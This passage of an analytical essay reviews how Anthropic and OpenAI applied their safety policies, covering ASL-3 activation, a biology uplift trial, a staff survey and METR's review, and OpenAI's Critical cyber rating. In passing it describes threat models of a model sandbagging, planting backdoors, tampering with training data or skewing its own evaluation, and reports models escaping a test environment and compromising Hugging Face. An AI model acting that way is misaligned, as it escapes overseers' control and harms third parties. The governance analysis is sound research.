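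Anthropic applied the burden less strictly to Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2. On both virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored above the threshold for ruling danger out, in a middle range where more evaluation was needed. Anthropic noted that the model was still below the threshold for ruling danger in, which is much easier to show. The weapons-plan trial had also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one released. On a multiple-choice virology test, every model beat the average expert, including one that Anthropic had already cleared, and the company treated the test as saturated. Deloitte's specialists did find Sonnet 4 about as capable as its predecessor, which supported the low rating. But the case for that rating still relied partly on a lack of proof of danger, which the affirmative-case rule was meant to exclude.

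Anthropic's employees did most of the judging. Its Frontier Red Team wrote the report on the models' abilities, and a separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised it. The company consulted outside experts on the final results. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then made the decision. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but the policy did not require anyone outside the company to agree.

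The decision was also easier because Anthropic had prepared for it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing its previous model, the company decided to put the new safeguards on its next frontier model whether or not it had shown they were necessary, because it wanted them working before it needed them. When the tests on Opus 4 proved inconclusive, Anthropic could therefore give the model a high rating and still release it. It could also remove the protections later if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

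Failing to rule out the next level, ASL-4, would have placed a much heavier burden on Anthropic. That level concerned help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic said it had ruled out ASL-4, but on thinner evidence. One expert questioned the models for two days, a set of creative biology questions had no agreed pass mark, and the models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computing tasks. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an online news report, pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. An Anthropic employee correctly replied that the policy did define the abilities that would trigger ASL-4. However, the policy left the safeguards to a future update.

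### The change to the security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats against which Anthropic promised to protect the model's weights. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as any employee who had access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote.

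Anthropic argued that theft by insiders added little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address, because few employees would be able to steal the model's weights. Its scenarios for biological weapons involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a way of wording prompts that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field, could make that possible more easily than theft. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, but there Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage by the AI itself.

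One AI safety researcher, writing the day after the release, doubted that the change was minor. Outsiders did not know how many employees had the relevant access, and it could have been a large share of the technical staff. The standard still covered organised criminals, but they often get in by taking over an insider's account, so a company that cannot stop its own staff may not be able to stop criminals either. Stolen weights could also spread and be put to uses nobody had planned for. The researcher suspected from the timing that the measures Anthropic had ready met the new standard but not the old one, in which case the company might have been in breach before the change. There were also innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. The researcher accepted that weaker security might be defensible for biological weapons, and thought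 that other companies' commitments were worse.

A later account from inside the company gives the critics some support. An adviser to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who later led a rewrite of the policy, wrote in February 2026 that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was meant to achieve. Some had believed it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which the adviser thought would have been unrealistic in the time available. This fits the reading that Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could deliver, though it does not establish a breach. The policy had stricter options for when the company could not meet a standard, including interim measures that gave the same assurance and, if those failed, withdrawing the model.

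The burden of proof applied to the model's rating but not to the wording of the safeguards. To keep Opus 4 at ASL-2, Anthropic would have needed documented tests and a written case that survived internal criticism. To reduce what ASL-3 required, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose an amendment and get the board's approval after consulting the Trust. They also had to publish the new text before it took effect and record the changes, which let outsiders object.

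### What a laboratory trial found

Anthropic's trial had measured how well people could write a plan, which is a weak guide to whether they could carry it out. A much larger trial that summer, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included Opus 4, and the researchers had the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

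Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

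Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave participants wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to choose. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

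The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had planned for. They had expected success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, they would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time. A null result was therefore likely either way, with a probability of about 64 percent if AI doubled the odds and about 95 percent if it made no difference. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely, and who learned only that the result was not significant, should lower the probability of a doubling from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

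Some features of the trial made the AI look less dangerous than it might be in practice. Participants had eight weeks, while Anthropic's threshold allowed a year. They received four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Other features made the AI look more dangerous. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. The researchers warn against treating the results as a worst case, particularly as models and users improve.

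### Whether it was a false alarm

In February 2026, nine months after the activation, the adviser wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite significant effort that included a large randomised trial. The evidence leans against the claim that Opus 4 by itself would have let many novices make a biological weapon. But the trial cannot show that the model was safe, which we would need to know before calling the decision a false alarm. Under the cost-ratio rule, the decision could have been right even if the model was safe.

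Later models have made the question less important in practice, since they are more capable than anything in the trial. Anthropic did not use the new evidence to go back to ASL-2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer commits the company to meeting its industry-wide safety recommendations unilaterally, but it still promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. That promise is not a finding that any particular model has crossed the threshold. If stronger models did need the protections, then by activating them for Opus 4, Anthropic paid for them some months early and gained practice in running them. But if a company can always answer that the next model will need the safeguards, no evidence about the current one will ever count as showing that they were unnecessary.

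### What the safeguards cost and achieved

The main deployment measure was a set of classifiers, AI models that check users' messages and Claude's answers and stop the exchange if it appears to concern weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers listed permitted and forbidden topics in plain language, had an AI generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. The output classifier rescores the answer as each new piece of text appears, so it can cut off an answer midway.

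The system increased the computing needed to answer queries by 23.7 percent and the share of requests refused in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the model blocked more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts with the system, compared with 14 percent without it.

The best-known evidence of the classifiers' strength came from an earlier prototype, which Anthropic invited 405 people to break, offering up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. That prototype refused far more legitimate requests than the later version, so the prototype's robustness and the later version's minor drawbacks belong to different systems. The later version was also trained on chemical weapons, whereas the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones. For Opus 4, Anthropic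 reported only that the extra computing was "moderate".

Later classifiers had smaller drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a check that needs very little computing monitors every exchange, backed by a larger classifier as a second stage. The system refused 0.05 percent of requests in ordinary use. It used less computing than any other version tested and was the hardest to break. An estimate made in early 2025 of how often caution would lead to refusals would therefore have been several times too high a year later. The refusals probably affect mostly people with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous biology. Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers after vetting their organisations.

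Staff effort is harder to quantify. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that a second person approve any access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. It had expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security work, and at activation it had 5.2 percent, some of whom it would surely have employed anyway. Staff in many departments also had to build the classifiers into products, handle complaints and decide on exemptions. The adviser was unsure whether the protection was worth the effort, and thought the focus on stolen weights may also have drawn effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company more secure in general.

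The adviser was much more confident that the policy had changed what the company did. The adviser wrote that Anthropic's models became harder to jailbreak on these topics than they would have been without this policy or a very similar one. Researchers prioritised the classifiers largely in response to the policy, by this account, and a public commitment got busy departments to cooperate. Sharma and colleagues confirm that they worked on the classifiers as part of those commitments. The adviser helped to invent such policies and so has an interest in their success, but was also arguing for abandoning much of this one. As a rough comparison, the researcher who criticised the insider exclusion thought in May 2025 that the leading models from OpenAI and Google were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed the threshold, and that their safeguards were much worse.

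Anthropic could follow the rule in this case and still release the model, because the safeguards were difficult but feasible to build. The safeguards required at the higher thresholds were not feasible, and the adviser describes enormous pressure to conclude that models fell below those thresholds.

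## Anthropic and automated research: a staff survey and a rewritten threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic again had a model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it could not clearly place below a threshold, and this time it chose the low rating. The threshold, AI R&D-4, concerned the automation of AI research. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The model's *System Card* (2026) gives two reasons to worry about this ability. AI progress might become so fast that the company's ways of assessing risk stop working, and a model that can automate AI research may soon automate research in other fields.

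The policy that had led Anthropic to activate ASL-3 for Opus 4 was still in force, so Anthropic again had to make an affirmative case for a low rating. A model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic also had to write a case identifying the most pressing risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and explaining how it had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. The next threshold, AI R&D-5, would have been far more demanding because it required security strong enough to keep states from stealing the model's weights.

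### Tests that no longer excluded the ability

Anthropic had built automated tests to help it show that a model was below AI R&D-4. Opus 4.6 passed most of them:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level machine-learning code | 100× | 190×, or 427× with experimental tools |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Improving a weaker model's score on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
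| Training a four-legged robot to move | 12 | about 21 and 22 in two versions |
| Short research tasks modelled on Anthropic's own | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests | 66% |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |

Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the low-level code 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 exceeded that speedup only with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work). The new scaffold more than doubled the model's best result, which suggested to Anthropic that ordinary tools were limiting its performance.

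The company concluded that most of these tests could no longer help rule out the ability, and planned to stop using them. Retiring a test that every new model passes makes sense, but these tests existed to support low ratings. Once a model passes them, an affirmative-case rule points towards the high rating unless the company has better evidence. Anthropic had some in its records of how staff used the model, which showed many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed and that a new human researcher would have found straightforward. But the company relied mostly on a survey.

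### Sixteen employees

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether three months of better tools and scaffolding could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their area. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

The company then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. Several had also given answers that seemed to conflict with these, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card therefore reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into such a replacement within three months.

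Anthropic had not fixed in advance what result would justify a low rating, but it expected a model above the threshold to get many affirmative answers from most parts of the company. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, while this one deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure. Heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, so asking only them could exaggerate the model's abilities. Anthropic also acknowledged that people who have used a model less know less about what it can do, and so might underestimate it.

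The written comments support the low rating better than the count does. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 lacked taste, struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of large bodies of code. Several thought that it had enough "raw power" for the job and that it sometimes finished a week's work in under a day with some guidance. Staff estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent.

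Anthropic called its finding "more tenuous than for any previous model" and described itself as being in a "gray zone". It thought it highly likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold. The finding went through the same internal review as the Opus 4 finding.

### What METR found

The survey reappeared in Anthropic's Risk Report of the same month, where the company argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

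One significant problem was that the lowest answer available on the most important question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was low, let alone below the 1 percent threshold in the earlier cost-ratio example. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

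The wording also favoured a low rating. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, and its opening line described staff's answers as a main input in ruling that level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to tell staff the survey's purpose, but suspected the framing would lead some of them to understate the model's abilities. It rated this a minor issue.

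METR gave the same rating to the follow-up conversations. Anthropic had questioned only the answers that implied higher risk, much as participants in the saliva experiment retested only unwelcome results. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

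One-sided checking biases a count even without pressure, but the effect can be small. Suppose that four of 16 employees believe a model has reached the threshold, and that a quarter of the believers and a quarter of the non-believers misread the question and tick the wrong box. Six people then give the high answer, three of them by mistake. If the company questions only those six, it corrects the three mistakes and is left with three high answers, missing the fourth believer, who ticked the low box. The bias is one person in 16, which is too small to reduce a substantial minority to zero. For Anthropic's count to fall from five to zero, either all five had misunderstood the question or some of them changed their minds when the company asked again.

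One of the five did not give a new answer. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, but the employee never directly said that the chance was below 50 percent. After the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not directly answer, so METR considered it inaccurate to report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR removed this criticism from the updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

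Other objections would apply even to a well-designed survey. METR's own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI helps them, and it was even more sceptical that they can judge what a model could do with better tools. It also thought full automation was the wrong thing to rule out, because AI progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction. Finally, METR wanted evidence for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before research into weapons or cyberattacks, which METR thought likely but Anthropic had not argued for.

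METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report. It was persuaded partly by private material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, and partly by evidence from outside the company. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

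Much of that outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. Months of uneventful public use can show that a release was safe, but a company cannot use them to justify the release beforehand. Anthropic's low rating was probably correct, but the company still had not met the burden that its policy set. A rating can be correct without meeting such a burden, because the company has to decide before anyone knows whether the rating is right.

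METR was also not fully independent, because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. Anthropic did not veto it or ask for redactions. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove sensitive details but not block a review.

### The report Anthropic wrote anyway

Anthropic rated Opus 4.6 below AI R&D-4 but still produced the written case that the threshold would have required. It had promised to do so when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of ability. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* concluded that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe through its own actions was "very low but not negligible".

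Anthropic argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursued dangerous goals, and that it had found no such goals in its tests of Opus 4.6. It also argued that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests, and that it was not good enough at concealed reasoning or long, complex plans to do much harm under the company's monitoring. Anthropic then examined eight specific routes to harm, such as the model deliberately doing poor safety research, planting back doors in code, or tampering with the data used to train its successors.

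This was a sensible way to handle the doubt. If the model was below the threshold, Anthropic had only written a report it didn't need. When a false alarm does so little harm, the cost-ratio rule favours caution even at a small probability of danger, and the exact rating matters much less. Anthropic compared the decision to its earlier one on Opus 4.

However, the report partly relied on the disputed judgment about the model's ability, since two of its four parts depend on what the model could not do. Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software used to evaluate it. The company did not think this had created a significant risk, but pointed out that a model with hidden goals could influence its own assessment in this way.

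### Version 3 of the policy

On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after launching Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had rated the model. The opening of the old policy, version 2.2, described it as Anthropic's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable, which meant the company would have to stop if it could not build those measures.

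Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic will promote them but no longer promises to follow them if other developers don't. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

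Anthropic replaced the old commitment largely with disclosure requirements. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what dangers its models pose and why it believes the benefits justify them. It must also keep a public list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grade its own progress toward them. It does not treat these goals as hard commitments, but it promises to try not to weaken them merely because it has failed to reach them.

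Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its new threshold for automated research. First, if Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

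These conditions reverse the burden of proof, because Anthropic now needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors before it has to delay. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information. It also does not promise to wait when a careless rival is close behind, which is when commercial pressure would be greatest.

The default rating also changed. A notably more capable model used to get the high rating if there was no affirmative case. Now the threshold for automated research applies only if Anthropic determines that a model has reached it. Risk Reports must still seriously investigate the case for danger, but if that investigation is inconclusive, the policy does not require Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed.

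### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic defined the threshold for automated research in four ways within six months:

| Policy | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Version 2.2, until February 2026 | A model that could do all the work of one entry-level remote researcher |
| Version 3.0, February | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Version 3.1, April | A doubling of the rate at which AI's overall abilities improve |
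| Version 3.4, July | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling of the rate of progress that seems likely to lead to still faster progress |

The threshold in version 3.0 could mean either that overall progress would double or that researchers would become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic revised the policy to specify the first meaning, and described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance. But progress also depends on computing power and other inputs, so doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double it. Anthropic's staff had already estimated, at the median, that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. METR warned that such estimates are unreliable, but under the second meaning they would have been some evidence that a model already in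 public use had reached the threshold.

In July Anthropic excluded another case. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, and AI systems doing research restored it to normal. Progress would be twice as fast as without them, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that if progress is constant or slowing overall, there may be good grounds to expect that trend to continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That aim is coherent, but it means AI could be doing most of the work of building its successors without crossing the threshold.

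Redefining a threshold can have the same effect as a downgrade, and the timing here invites suspicion. Anthropic predicted in early February that its next models could well cross AI R&D-4, and later that month replaced it with a much more distant threshold. Version 3 retains something of the lower threshold in a separate category for AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. Anthropic promises to assess that risk in its reports, so the sabotage case it volunteered for Opus 4.6 is now a regular requirement. The sabotage case in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims, up from four in February.

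The new threshold is closer to the old AI R&D-5, which also concerned a dramatic acceleration of progress. AI R&D-5 obliged Anthropic to protect its models' weights against states. Anthropic now recommends a similar level of security to the industry, while its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security. It must obtain an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model above the threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk, so a higher threshold delays that duty. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand a review earlier, and it must approve the reviewers.

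### When the Board and the Trust must agree

Anthropic kept one clearly asymmetric rule for itself, which covers the argument that a release is acceptable because it adds little to the risks other developers already create. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and inform the Board and the Trust afterwards. If this marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

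The extra approvals make sense because a company can use this argument at almost any level of danger, as long as its rivals are equally dangerous. The policy also requires Anthropic to acknowledge significant risks from its models even when it thinks they add little to the overall risk. But the rule applies only after the company has judged absolute risk across the industry to be high. If the two executives conclude that the risk is low, they can approve the report alone. A mistaken low rating therefore gets less scrutiny than an honest admission of high risk, so the Board and the Trust should examine low ratings too.

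### Whether costly rules distort the ratings

The adviser who led the rewrite defended it by arguing that the old policy's consequences had distorted Anthropic's assessments of risk. The safeguards for the upper thresholds were not feasible, so a high rating would have forced the company to stop while its competitors continued, and everyone who examined the evidence knew this. On this view, a company is more likely to admit to a danger if doing so doesn't force it to shut down.

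The argument fits what psychologists know about motivated reasoning. It also fits Anthropic's decision to accept a high rating for Opus 4 when it had the safeguards ready. The survey on Opus 4.6 fits less well. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required only a report that Anthropic was already writing, yet the questions and follow-ups still favoured a low rating. Perhaps staff were looking ahead to the more demanding threshold above it. Or perhaps a company tends to underrate its own models even when little depends on the answer, in which case making the consequences less demanding will help less than the adviser hopes.

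Removing the consequences also removes much of the reason for having a rating. The ASL-3 commitment got busy departments to cooperate, which a rating that required nothing of anyone probably wouldn't do. A company could reduce the pressure in other ways, such as letting outsiders decide the rating or attaching a demanding but achievable safeguard to each threshold.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, narrowly sides with Anthropic in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company would not follow. It values the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, but observes that both still depend largely on the company's own account of itself. It thinks that whether the change does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

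Critics see this as a broken promise. Anthropic replies that it could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The adviser conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself irrevocably. The critics have the stronger argument on whether the warning applied, because it concerned a situation in which careless rivals made restraint futile, and Anthropic dropped the commitment while acknowledging that no developer had yet had to pause while others went ahead.

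Anthropic had relaxed its rules before, sometimes after failing to meet them. In its first year under the policy, it finished one round of tests three days late, and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It also found that some of its tests had not been designed to show a required sixfold safety margin, and dropped the requirement. Anthropic disclosed both lapses. It said that the short interval had led to rushed work, and that nobody could yet forecast abilities well enough to guarantee the margin. Each reason is plausible by itself, but if a company rewrites a rule whenever the rule proves difficult, the rule will not constrain it for long.

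GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequately replacing them. In 2025, OpenAI had already given itself a way to weaken its commitments, through a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei described the decision as proactive and not a response to any incident. Anthropic had already moved dozens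 of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that day, though the announcement also contained other news.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using an advanced new model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei had already argued that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

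No rule in the company's policy appears to have required any of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the measures "voluntary and unilateral". The policy promises delays only for models above the threshold for automated research, and Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its successors without human intervention, though it might in the near future. That would put Anthropic's models below the part of the threshold about replacing its researchers, but it does not establish whether progress has doubled. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times article, reported on the day of the flotation that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Even if that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic would have had to delay only if it had the necessary evidence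 about its competitors.

The postponement puts a burden on Anthropic, which promises to extend it if its progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January. But Anthropic will judge that progress itself. Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time. On 2 December, two days after the announcement, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy.

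## OpenAI and the Critical cybersecurity threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. It released the model 27 days later, after confirming that Astra had reached that level and concluding that the safeguards were good enough. In August OpenAI treated doubt as a reason for caution, as Anthropic had with Opus 4. But the release depended on a second judgment, about the safeguards, which OpenAI also made itself.

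### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

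In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

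Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must protect the model's weights and have strong safeguards against misuse. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using the model widely inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

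OpenAI sets the standard for ending the halt, so that instruction is less strict than it looks. The 2025 version of the framework gave detailed examples of safeguards only for High, and OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical.

To rate a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a "holistic judgment". It can ask for deeper study, such as work by outside experts. If the model's results stay below the preset scores, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend nothing further. A rating below the threshold is therefore the default, because OpenAI doesn't have to make an affirmative case for it.

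Some of the testing rules do favour caution. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the best tools available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI is supposed to overcome the underperformance or use a conservative upper estimate of the model's capability.

Before recommending release of a High or Critical model, the advisory group must be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework does not define how confident the group must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, found the new version clearer than the old one but objected that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment".

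The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members, makes all final decisions and can act without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a release warrants them, but nobody outside the company has to agree to its decisions.

### Two reasons for pausing

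OpenAI was already pausing work because of a separate incident when it announced its doubts about Astra. In July, its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but some of the pauses that followed affected its training.

| Work paused | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI soon restored a restricted way to run code, then cleared other work case by case |
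| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some Astra training | Hugging Face incident | Smaller-scale work resumed after two weeks |
| Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | Higher safety requirements for training | OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Possible Critical rating | Work could resume once it met the controls; much was still paused on 18 August |

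(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful work.) The reasons overlap more than the table shows. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for the two-week pause and the delay to the company's largest run. In September, *Path to Astra* (2026) linked the pause to the incident alone. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

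OpenAI acted quickly on the possible Critical rating. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, based on a few days of evaluations and the views of experts. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring the model for risky behaviour wherever it worked as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity.

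OpenAI arguably acted sooner than its framework required. The framework calls for work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and for extreme caution when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical. Being unable to rule out Critical is a weaker condition than either. If OpenAI had waited for the evidence it cited on 1 September, the new controls would have come 25 days later.

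It is less clear whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt development. It stopped Astra work that did not meet the new controls and let the rest continue. This may have complied with the instruction, either because OpenAI had not yet confirmed the rating or because the new controls served as the missing Critical standard. On 1 September, OpenAI did specify that Critical safeguards must stop malicious users from getting the most dangerous help, and must detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

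OpenAI seems to have been slow to update the framework itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting it, but OpenAI released Astra under thresholds with the same wording as in 2025. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was still working on a framework for this.

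### Was the pause late or partial?

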